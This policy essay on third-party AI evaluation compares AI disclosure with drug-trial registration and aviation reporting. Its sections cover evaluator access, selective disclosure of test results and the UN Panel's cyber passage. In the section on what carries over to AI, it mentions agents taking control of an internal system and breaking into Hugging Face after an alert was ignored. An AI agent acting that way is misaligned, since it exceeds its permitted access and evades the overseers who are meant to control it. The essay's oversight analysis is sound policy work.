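Companies also worry about lawsuits. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could order an AI company to hand over a candid safety report too. While hosting evaluators remains voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing them. That seems to be the best argument for making some access compulsory.

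### From access to evidence

An evaluator may spend months in a company's offices and learn something important that outsiders never get to assess. Better access alone does not solve this problem, which Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) identifies in its title.

If an engineer tells Apollo Research that staff routinely ignore a certain alert, Apollo's terms prevent it from publishing this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule guards against an engineer's mistake, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate remark out of the report if no record supports it. Apollo can still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo calls its right to explain such limits "meta-transparency".

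Even when findings are published, companies may do little about them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) covers 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. Its researchers judged that 179 of the findings showed a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding.

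The 86% of findings counted as having no company response may include problems that companies fixed, because a company that fixed a problem quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. Companies sometimes have good reason to keep quiet about a security fix. The study also ends before the hosting programmes of autumn 2026 began. One of its four researchers, Stephen Casper, helped write the GovAI-led paper, so the two works are not fully independent arguments for stronger oversight.

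The result still shows that outsiders can verify little. Governments also seldom acted on adverse findings. The Belfer Center study tracked 211 of them and found that 40 were used in policy in some way, but it found binding action in only one case.

A company's response to a reviewer's findings can be made visible. In its review of part of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) published its original assessment and an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make, with an appendix on the differences. A panel could ask for something similar for every serious finding, showing what the company changed, when, and who tested the change.

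### What a panel could learn from people inside

A panel with no staff inside a company could ask embedded evaluators to check whether the company's disclosures are complete. If the panel picks entries from the company's list of tests and asks for their logs, it can catch a false entry but not a missing one. An embedded evaluator can find missing entries by starting from the logs and checking whether each run appears on the list.

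Suppose a company started 200 test runs and left 20 of them off its list. An evaluator who picks 30 runs at random from the logs and checks them against the list has about a 97% chance of finding at least one that was left off. The evaluator would only need to tell the panel how many of the 30 were missing from the list, so the check would reveal no test questions or trade secrets. It would work only if the logs were complete, which the evaluator would have to test separately.

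Evaluators could also tell the panel what they asked for and did not get. If Apollo reports that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about its monitoring, the panel can ask OpenAI about it. If several companies refuse requests on the same subject, they might share a weakness, or they might all have good reason to keep the information secret.

Comparing companies would be harder, because METR can look broadly at Anthropic while Apollo is investigating one kind of misbehaviour at OpenAI. A worrying report about one company and a reassuring report about the other would not show which is safer. The panel could ask all embedded evaluators the same few questions, such as what share of agent activity the company monitors and how many serious findings remain unresolved after three months. At a company without embedded evaluators, the panel would have to rely on the company's own answers, as METR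 mostly did when it asked about company practices.

All of this depends on the evaluators' contracts. The right to publish a redacted report does not necessarily include the right to show a panel the unredacted version or answer its questions privately. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could send a largely unredacted report to a government body when a serious problem remains unresolved. A contract could name a scientific panel as another recipient, but the company would have to agree before the evaluators found anything.

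## How selective disclosure misleads

Both scores in the system card for the invented model Larch 3 were accurate, but the passage gave a false impression of how close the model had come to the company's threshold. This is selective disclosure, in which a company misleads through its choice of which true information to release.

Corporate positioning means using disclosure to gain sales, investment, regulatory favour or a reputation for safety that the full evidence would not support. A panel can recognise it by asking whether the audience would still grant the benefit after seeing everything the company knows. The panel does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

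Positioning differs from lying because each statement is true. Larch 3's maker would have lied if it had reported 31% for the run that scored 56%. Positioning also differs from ordinary good publicity, in which a company shows its best work but the rest would support the same conclusion. If every run of the intrusion test had scored near 31%, the company could have published only one without misleading anyone.

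### Why silence should give a company away

A well-known argument in economics implies that selective disclosure should not work. Grossman made a version of it in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Milgrom in *Good news and bad news* (1981). In Milgrom's version, buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable.

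Suppose ten AI companies have verified safety ratings, one at each level from 1 to 10. Customers know this, but not which company has which rating, so they treat a silent company as average, or 5.5. The companies rated 6 to 10 therefore gain by showing their ratings. The companies still silent now average 3, so those rated 4 and 5 show theirs too. That lowers the average to 2, so the company rated 3 shows its rating, and then the company rated 2 does the same. Only the worst company stays silent, and customers can infer that its rating is 1. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked reliably, governments would not need to require disclosure.

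Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed the research and listed eight assumptions behind the result. For AI companies, the argument mainly needs these conditions:

- outsiders know that the company has the evidence;
- the company can prove what it shows;
- showing it costs nothing;
- the results fall on a single scale that everyone reads in the same way;
- the audience notices silence and assumes the worst.

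Proof is often possible, because an outsider can rerun a test. The other conditions often fail.

Outsiders rarely know which tests an AI company has run. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explains that managers may withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the firm's earnings, partly because investors cannot be sure the managers have it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality tests are occasionally inconclusive. If he gets a bad result, he keeps quiet, and buyers think better of the product than it deserves because they cannot distinguish him from a seller who learned nothing. Similarly, an AI company that publishes nothing about a bioweapons test may have had a bad result or never run the test.

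Disclosure can also harm the company that discloses, and Robert Verrecchia added this to the theory in 1983. If a company lost the equivalent of two points by showing its rating, the companies rated 1 to 4 would all stay silent. The company rated 4 would be left with 2 if it disclosed, but customers would credit it with the silent group's average of 2.5 if it didn't. For an AI company, the harm includes helping rivals and attackers. This harm is real, but it also gives a company with a bad result a respectable reason to say nothing.

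Results may also be hard to compare. If one AI company publishes results from a biology test and another from a hacking test, readers won't easily notice what each left out. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, found that when products have several qualities and customers want different things, a firm may choose not to disclose even if disclosure is free, whether its product is good or bad.

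Finally, many people do not notice when information is withheld. Dranove and Jin point out that restaurants usually did not show their hygiene reports until regulators made them, and that patients may keep believing their own hospital is above average. Companies in an industry may also all prefer not to disclose if bad news about one product would put customers off the others.

### Five tests and one clearance

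Suppose that a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. A test clears a dangerous model 30% of the time, by mistake, and a safe model 90% of the time. The company announces a single test in advance, runs it and reports that the model passed. The probability that the model is dangerous is now:

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%

Now suppose that the company runs five independent tests and publishes one clearance if it gets any. A dangerous model fails all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the company has a clearance to show 83% of the time. With a safe model, it almost always has one (1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999%). The probability of danger after the announcement is:

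(0.5 × 0.832) / (0.5 × 0.832 + 0.5 × 1.000) = 0.416 / 0.916 = 45%

The announcement is nearly worthless as evidence because almost any model would have led to the same one. But a reader who believes the company ran only one test will still estimate the danger at 25%.

A full list of the five results would be far more informative than the announcement:

| Tests that cleared the model | Probability that it is dangerous |
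|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 64% |
| 2 of 5 | 97% |
| 1 of 5 | 99.9% |

The same published clearance could therefore come from a model that is almost certainly safe or from one that is almost certainly dangerous.

These figures change if the tests are correlated, meaning that they tend to give the same result. If all five always agree, they amount to one test. The company then gains nothing by choosing which result to disclose, and the probability of danger after one clearance is 25% again. However, five clearances are then no more informative than one, so a full list of passes also leaves the probability at 25% instead of 0.4%. Real tests fall somewhere in between. If the five agree completely half the time and are independent the other half, the probability of danger is 37% after one selected clearance and 17% after five clearances. A panel therefore needs to know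 which tests shared questions, software, graders or a checkpoint.

In the example, the company also benefits from keeping outsiders unsure whether it ran a test. If they know that it ran a single test and the company publishes nothing, they can infer that the model failed, which raises their estimate of the probability of danger to 88%. If they think there was only an even chance that the company ran the test, silence raises their estimate to just 61%.

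### Benchmarks, launch dates and warnings

An AI company can choose among many benchmarks and several ways of scoring each one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), an experiment on how the software around a model affects its measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent effect. Each extra scoring method works like another test in the example. However, the company gains less from choosing among methods that score the same answers, because their results are correlated.

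Companies also control the timing of disclosure. They can finish their tests before announcing a model, while most outsiders can start only afterwards. By the time outsiders have results, customers and journalists may have accepted the company's figures. Even a prompt outside check may not prevent this. ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's lower score on launch day, but the misleading comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol spread anyway.

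Alarming claims can serve a company too. An announcement that a new model can find flaws in almost any software warns governments, but it also advertises the model's capability to customers and investors. A company may want to look more dangerous to one audience and safer to another, so readers cannot correct for bias by assuming that it always understates danger or always exaggerates it. A company that holds a model back gives up sales, which is some evidence that it means the warning, but restricting access can also make the model more desirable. A commercial motive does not make the warning false, and a company that finds a real danger should publicise it.

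### The UN Panel's cyber passage

A complaint about the UN Panel's July report raises all of these problems. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on a security blog, objects to a passage about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the post, the passage rests entirely on three sources with an interest in the matter: Anthropic's technical page on the model, Anthropic's announcement of a defensive programme called Project Glasswing, and an article by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and took part in the programme. The Panel had warned about relying on developers' goodwill 20 pages earlier.

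The report's references support most of this. In the passage, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the Glasswing announcement and Mozilla's article. It cites the technical page elsewhere, for the point that nobody outside verifies developers' risk thresholds. The passage's only other citation is for a remark about biological and other physical threats. The blog is also wrong that the Panel cited nothing published after the April launch, because Mozilla's article dates from May.

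A worse fault, which the blog does not mention, is that most of the passage's specific claims have no citation. These include the claims about a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and a score of 83.1% on a hacking benchmark. A reader cannot tell who ran that benchmark. The Panel also reports that Firefox's monthly security fixes rose from 20–30 to 423 and calls this a 1,000% surge, but by its own figures the increase is at least 1,300%.

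flyingpenguin also complains that the Panel left out contrary evidence. It says that AISLE had used eight freely downloadable models to reproduce Anthropic's best-known findings by April, and that this disproves the claim that the OpenBSD flaw demonstrated frontier ability. Such a result would not show that the flaw was unreal. Its weight depends on whether AISLE's models searched the whole system or only code already known to contain the flaw, which is a much easier task. The blog's author had been disputing Anthropic's claims since April and resented the Panel's neglect of his own work, so he was not a neutral judge either. Still, the Panel's job includes recording scientific disagreement, and the passage records none.

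The case for citing Anthropic is that, at first, only the company and its chosen partners could use the model. Without their information, the Panel would have had to leave out a development that governments needed to know about. Outsiders can also check some of the claims, because anyone can examine a flaw in public software such as OpenBSD once developers have fixed it. It is much harder to check how many searches failed or how many false alarms the model raised, and a company would leave out those figures if it wanted to impress.

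flyingpenguin proposes that no capability claim should enter a UN assessment on a vendor's word alone. That rule would let a company keep a dangerous ability out of the assessment by refusing access to everyone else. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, make a more workable demand. If the Panel relies on developers' evidence, it should explain how it corrects for the source. In this passage it could have written "Anthropic reports" before each of the company's claims, named anyone who had confirmed the claim, and stated that the number of failed attempts was unknown.

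Attribution belongs in the sentence itself because many readers never reach the references. According to flyingpenguin, the full report was published only in English and French, but the summary was published in all six official UN languages. The blog concludes that readers of the other four languages got the vendor's claims without the context. However, the summary leaves out the Mythos findings, so it did not give those readers the claims.

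### Registration, lists and signatures

Registering a test plan limits a company's ability to choose its evidence after seeing the results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that, before deciding whether to release a model, companies register the kinds of harm they will test for, how they will choose the test cases, the lowest failure rate they want to detect and the rule for their decision.

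A small test can miss a rare danger. If a model gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of catching it. At a rate of 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 attempts for the same chance. A company that registers 300 attempts and sees no failures can claim that the rate is probably below 1%, but not that the model never fails.

Registration does not have to be public. McCaslin and colleagues give full marks on this point if a company has shared its plan with a credible third party, and a scientific panel could fill that role. Registering the plan with a panel would protect the test questions and prevent the company from changing its threshold later.

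Pre-registration is "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", according to *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The paper's own experiment shows that pre-registration is practical. Its researchers registered 29 dimensions of their analysis, decided in advance to treat differences of up to two percentage points as not meaningful, and reported where they departed from the plan. Reuel and colleagues cite a proposed protocol, PREP-eval, that would give companies a common way to register and report their evaluations.

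Registering tests in advance would not be enough to prevent selective disclosure, because a company could register five tests and report one. It could also run a test privately and register it only after seeing a good result. The panel therefore also needs the full, dated list of tests. The list should include unplanned tests, marked as exploratory, so that researchers can follow a hunch without waiting for permission. Medicine adopted registration after a similar problem with unpublished drug trials.

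A named senior executive should then sign a statement that the list is complete. For Larch 3, the statement might read:

> This list covers every test of Larch 3's hacking ability that our staff or contractors started before its release, including tests they abandoned. We marked each entry from which we withheld details.

Leaving out the run of 17 March would make this statement false, which is easier to prove and punish than a misleading editorial choice. Having to sign it also gives the executive a reason to ask staff how they compiled the list. If someone later finds a missing test, the company should have to correct the statement.

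Besides discouraging companies from testing, these rules could distort what they work on. Dranove and Jin describe research suggesting that public ratings may lead hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. An AI company might similarly train its models to do well on the tests it reports while neglecting other dangers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies keep some test material under controlled access, which would make it harder to train models for the tests. Independent evaluators would also judge whether a test's design can support the company's claim, since even a complete list of tests is weak evidence if the tests are weak. They would need to have no funding ties that could affect that judgement.

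A company could also mislead people by using the panel's name to advertise. It could truthfully say "We submitted our safety evidence to the UN's scientific panel" even if the panel had not opened the files or had found them alarming. The panel's report says that mentioning a company's products does not imply UN endorsement, but people who see only the company's press release will not read that disclaimer.

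To submit evidence, a company should have to agree not to present the submission as the panel's approval. It could state the date and subject of the submission, and add that the panel had not endorsed the model. Once the panel published its findings, the company could quote them if it linked to the full text and included any serious reservations. If the company broke these terms, the panel could publish a correction naming the company.

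## Drug trials: registration, full reports and confidential monitoring boards

For decades, drug companies could choose which of their trials to publish. They now have to register many trials when the trials start and post the results by a deadline. Europe's regulator publishes the full reports behind many approvals. In some trials, outside experts monitor results that the company is not allowed to see.

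### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

A company that wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug must register its supporting trials with the agency before they begin, stating which outcome it will measure and how. After the trials, it gives the agency the raw data, and FDA statisticians check the analysis. The company therefore cannot hide a failed trial from the FDA or quietly replace the outcome it promised to measure.

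In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) took the FDA's reviews of 74 placebo-controlled trials of 12 approved antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching journal articles to find out what doctors had missed.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
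|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

According to the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) had succeeded, but the FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51%). The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so size does not explain why they went unpublished. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the planned main outcome had shown no significant benefit. Nine of these articles omitted that outcome, and the other two gave more prominence to a better result.

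To measure how much this exaggerated the drugs' benefits, Turner and colleagues calculated an effect size for each trial, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation. The average effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% higher. In the FDA's data for the published trials alone, it was 0.37. Roughly 0.06 of the gap therefore came from missing trials, and 0.04 from the way articles reported the published ones. Requiring companies to publish every trial but letting them choose what to emphasise would have fixed only part of the problem.

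The drugs still did better than placebo in the full record. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them.

The FDA already had the evidence, but for eight of the drugs the researchers had to use reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Doctors relied on journal articles when prescribing, without the full record that the FDA used to make its decisions. An AI panel that received all the evidence but published none of it could leave the public in the same position.

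*Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of known cases, found the problem in research on 40 medical conditions, so antidepressants were not unusual. Reporting bias can also hide harm. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* (2026) reports that SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline, concealed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

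### Registration and the duty to post results

Registration creates a dated public entry for a trial, with its design and main outcome. Anyone can then see if no results follow, or if an article reports a different main outcome from the one registered.

In 2004, the editors of leading medical journals announced that, from 2005, they would require trials to be registered before the first patient enrolled as a condition of publication. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) reports that registrations rose by 73% in about five months. The editors had no legal power, but researchers and companies wanted to publish in their journals. Even so, many journals have since published unregistered trials.

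A 2007 US law added a duty to report results. For most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices after the earliest stage, the sponsor (the organisation responsible for the trial) must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must also post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. The sponsor enters the results in standard tables, so it can't use rejection by a journal as an excuse for not reporting them.

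Reporting improved after these changes. Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison using 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 unsuccessful trials (47%), compared with about a tenth for the older drugs. The inflation of the average effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and to almost nothing when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

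Their list of trials also suggests that registration itself helped. All 22 trials with a registry number appeared in a journal, though two unsuccessful ones appeared only in a pooled article that made them look positive. Six of the eight trials without a number never appeared. This is weak evidence that registration made the difference, because five of those six concerned a single drug. Lawsuits and bad publicity may also have changed companies' behaviour without any new rules.

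Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, found a similar change across psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors posted results for 10 of 101 trials before the law applied and for all 41 afterwards. Of the unsuccessful trials, 10 of 29 were never published in a journal before the law applied, compared with none of 6 afterwards.

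Posting a trial's results does not guarantee that the journal article will be accurate. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared late-stage trials in high-impact journals with their ClinicalTrials.gov entries and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of them. The comparison would have been impossible without the database.

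### A law without fines

The trials that Zou and colleagues studied had all supported successful applications to the FDA. For trials in general, compliance was much worse.

The rule that settled which trials the law covered did not take effect until 2017. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked every trial whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 63.8% of the 4,209 trials, and had done so on time for 40.9%. Compliance had stopped improving in mid-2018.

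After adjustment for other differences, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and hospitals. US government trials did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. Large sponsors with many trials were far more likely to report than small ones, which suggests that some failures came from poor administration rather than a wish to hide bad news. Having a named executive sign for an AI company's list of tests would also help prevent administrative failures.

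The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that it could have collected over $4 billion by the time of their study, but they found no record of any fine or other enforcement. The agency told them it preferred voluntary compliance.

In April the FDA (2026) announced that it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing trial results. Results were still missing for 29.6% of trials very likely to be covered by the reporting requirement, somewhat better than the 36% in 2019, although the two analyses selected trials differently. The Good Men Project reported that by autumn the agency had issued only eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2017 and had never fined anyone. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent letters to two more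 companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

Enforcement that takes little effort can work. The notices that the FDA did send mostly led sponsors to comply, according to UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines. Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem* describes a rise in reporting after Europe's regulator emailed researchers about missing results, even though the regulator had no power to punish them. Reminders probably work best on sponsors who forgot to report, since a company with a damaging result has a stronger reason to ignore them.

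Both methods depend on knowing which results are missing. DeVito's team runs a public website that lists each overdue trial and its sponsor. The team can do this only because trials have public entries with dates.

### Full reports and the Tamiflu dispute

A journal article summarises a trial in perhaps ten pages. The clinical study report that a company writes for regulators can run to thousands and includes the trial plan, any changes to it, the statistical methods and detailed tables of harms. The dispute over Tamiflu, Roche's influenza drug, showed how much these reports can matter.

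Governments stockpiled Tamiflu for a pandemic partly because they expected it to prevent pneumonia and keep people out of hospital. The UK alone spent £424 million on it. Much of the evidence for these benefits came from a 2003 article that pooled ten Roche trials, only two of which had appeared in journals. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, had relied on this article in its review. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that the reviewers had never seen most of the trials.

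The reviewers, led by Tom Jefferson, asked Roche for the data. Roche offered access under a confidentiality agreement that would have barred them from revealing that the agreement existed, and the reviewers refused. They obtained parts of the reports from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which approves drugs for the EU. Roche finally supplied full reports in 2013.

Jefferson and colleagues published their new review in April 2014. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3, but the reviewers found no reliable evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. The apparent protection against pneumonia depended largely on patients' unverified reports. In trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the effect was not statistically significant. The drug also caused nausea and vomiting.

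Other researchers disagreed. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues analysed individual patients' records and found fewer hospital admissions among people with confirmed influenza. Roche had funded that work through a grant to a foundation. In 2023 Hanula and colleagues pooled 15 trials and again found no clear reduction in admissions among infected patients. The full reports did not end the dispute, but they let both sides argue about which patients to count and how to diagnose pneumonia, rather than whether eight trials had shown what Roche claimed.

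In 2014, the EMA adopted a policy of publishing clinical reports for applications submitted from 2015 onward. Once it has decided on a drug, it publishes the main reports, trial plans and statistical methods online, without details that could identify patients. Readers must agree not to use the reports to win approval for a competing product.

A company can ask the EMA to black out commercially confidential information, which the policy defines as information that is not already public and whose release may undermine the company's legitimate economic interests. The company has to justify each deletion, and the agency decides whether to accept it. The agency generally does not treat trial results as commercially confidential. In its report on the first year, it said it had accepted about a quarter of the deletions companies proposed on these grounds, and that they affected about 0.01% of 1.3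 million pages.

The policy was expensive to run. The EMA suspended most publication in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and began to resume it only in 2023. A panel that promises to review every redaction will need staff to do it.

### Experts who see the results first

Registration and full reports help people judge a trial after it ends, but a data monitoring committee can act while patients are still taking the drug. The committee usually consists of a few doctors and a statistician from outside the company, who meet at set intervals to compare the drug group's results with the control group's.

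The company does not see this comparison. Staff who knew that a drug was failing might treat patients differently, change the trial or sell their shares. Early results are also unreliable. If someone checks a trial five times and stops as soon as the result passes the usual 5% test for significance, a drug that does nothing will appear to have an effect about 14% of the time. Committees therefore require much stronger evidence to stop a trial early for success.

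A written charter sets the monitoring committee's rules before it sees any results. The charter specifies who may serve, which conflicts of interest members must declare, who prepares the confidential figures, how often the committee meets and what evidence would justify stopping the trial. The committee normally tells the company only whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The company makes the final decision, but if it ignored advice to stop, it would have to defend that choice to regulators and patients' families.

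In December 2006, the monitoring board for a trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, told Pfizer that 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 in the control group. Pfizer, which had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the drug, abandoned it the same day.

A monitoring board can also get a misleading announcement corrected. In March 2021 AstraZeneca reported that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a large trial. The trial's board had seen newer data and wrote to the company and US health agencies that the announcement appeared to rely on outdated figures. One of the agencies made the warning public within a day, and AstraZeneca soon revised the figure to 76%. The board could do this partly because a US government institute, rather than AstraZeneca, had appointed it. In many trials the company chooses and pays the board, which may have no one outside the company to warn.

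### What carries over to AI

A late-stage drug trial typically measures how set doses of a fixed substance affect one main outcome in a defined group of patients. An AI model has thousands of uses, and its maker can retrain it or give it new tools within days.

Some AI studies resemble drug trials. To test whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, researchers can randomly assign some novices to use the model and others to use only the internet. They can fix the main outcome and the number of participants in advance, as in medicine. Most AI tests have no control group, and no single outcome could summarise a model's safety, so a company would have to register an outcome for each danger and report them all. With 20 independent outcomes and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, even a harmless model would produce one false alarm on average.

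| Mechanism in medicine | What would have to change for AI |
|---|---|
| Registration of each trial | An entry for each test plan, tied to a model version, with unplanned tests added as they start |
| Results within a year | Results before release or wider internal use, because a company may replace the model within a year |
| Publication of full reports | Full reports to the panel, with public versions that leave out dangerous methods |
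| Monitoring committee with a charter | Continuous monitoring of long training runs and internal use, with written triggers for a pause |

Linking each test result to a specific version of the model matters most. A drug company can't test one molecule and sell another under the same approval, but the maker of the invented model Larch 3 released a checkpoint that nobody had tested. A panel would need a rule for when an old result no longer applies, for instance after further training, a new set of tools or the removal of a safeguard.

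The EMA's way of handling redactions suits AI companies better than its practice of publishing nearly everything, because a transcript of a successful cyberattack might help someone harm others, while trial results rarely would. The company could propose each redaction and give its reasons, and someone else would decide.

Monitoring committees would need the largest change, because they often meet months apart. In the summer of 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI set aside an alert that came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. An outside board could have helped only if it had received the alert at once and its charter had required stopping the test when agents took control of an internal system. Such a board would also need to be able to write to a public authority without the company's permission, as AstraZeneca's board could.

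None of these changes would provide the FDA's main source of power, which is that a company cannot sell a new drug without its approval. Zou and colleagues found that sponsors had posted results for every post-2007 trial in their sample, all of which supported approved uses. DeVito and colleagues looked at all trials with results due and found that sponsors had reported well under half of them on time. The samples differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that companies file complete records when they need something from the recipient.

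Even the FDA loses much of this power once it approves a drug. In 2021 it approved Tavneos, a treatment for rare autoimmune diseases, on condition that the manufacturer run a further safety study with 300 patients. KFF Health News' *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (2026) reports that about four years later, only 21 had enrolled. By then the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug. AI companies often keep changing their models after release, so a panel would need much of its evidence after release too, when drug regulators have found it hardest to get.

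## Aviation and nuclear power: candid reports under confidentiality

Aircraft and nuclear reactors stay in service for decades, so the people responsible for their safety need evidence long after approval. Often only a pilot or a plant operator knows that something nearly went wrong. In the United States, both industries encourage candid reports by promising confidentiality, while the law separately requires reports of the most serious events.

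### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop near Washington's Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

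The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 and soon asked NASA to receive the reports. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and it recognised that this would make them reluctant to trust the programme, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA has no such powers. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

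Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else can send in a report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe what happens to it:

1. The reporter describes the event on a form. A strip on the form holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts with long experience in aviation read the report within five working days.
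3. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. In both cases the name stays on.
4. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix it.
5. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy.
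6. Analysts delete anything else that could identify a person and add selected reports to a public database. NASA then destroys the originals.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except when they concern crimes or accidents. It can still act on a violation that it discovers in some other way. Even then, it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

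- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot should have noticed it.

The stamped strip proves that the pilot met the deadline. The FAA can still record the violation, so the protection covers the penalty only.

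Excluding crimes and accidents stops people from using a confidential report to escape an investigation. Confidential reporting for AI would need a similarly clear boundary, which is hard to draw while official definitions of an incident differ.

The immunity would also need to change. Pilots mainly fear losing their licences, and the FAA can remove that fear because it issues them. An engineer at an AI company who set aside an alert has more reason to fear being fired or sued by the employer. A regulator's promise would not help much, so the company would have to give up its right to retaliate, or a law would have to remove that right.

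### What the reports can and cannot show

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976. It says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, though it received only 8,846 in February 2026. That month, it issued 36 alerts on subjects such as airport procedures and faulty equipment. It also publishes research studies and a monthly newsletter with excerpts from reports.

Confidential reporting is expensive if experts have to read every report. The public database contains only some of the reports. An older InvestigateWest article said that NASA fully processed and posted about 20% of them, and quoted the system's director as saying that its funding had been flat since 1997.

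Pilots also report for reasons other than protecting themselves. In 2018 AOPA, an association of pilots, said that about 42% of reports had nothing to do with rule-breaking, so the reporters had no punishment to be immune from.

However, the number of reports does not show how often something goes wrong. NASA received 107,879 in 2019, about 39% fewer in 2020, when the pandemic kept aircraft on the ground, and 106,087 in 2023. These changes do not show whether flying became safer or more dangerous. The FAA lists other problems, including that some groups report more readily than others and that NASA does not check most reports. Even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence. The FAA advises against using the reports to measure trends, but considers them very effective for finding hazards.

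From 2001 to 2004, NASA tried to measure incident rates by asking more than 29,000 pilots how much they had flown and how many incidents they had seen. Wood (2009), in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, reported that the National Research Council advised against using the answers to measure rates or trends. Many pilots gave implausibly large numbers, and others rounded their flying hours, a problem the National Academies thought NASA could have reduced by asking pilots to check their logbooks. An AI panel that wants incident rates should therefore get agent-hours from computer logs rather than staff estimates.

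### Pooling the airlines' data

Aircraft also carry instruments that record every flight. In 2007 the FAA and the airlines began pooling these recordings with reports from airline staff in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, looks after the data.

According to ASIAS, each airline still owns the data it submits, and no other participant can access it directly. Nobody may use the data for punishment, and participants may use it only to find, monitor and reduce safety problems that affect the whole aviation system. That restriction rules out using a rival's data to win customers, although the published principles contain nothing about competition between airlines. MITRE must have no commercial interest in the data.

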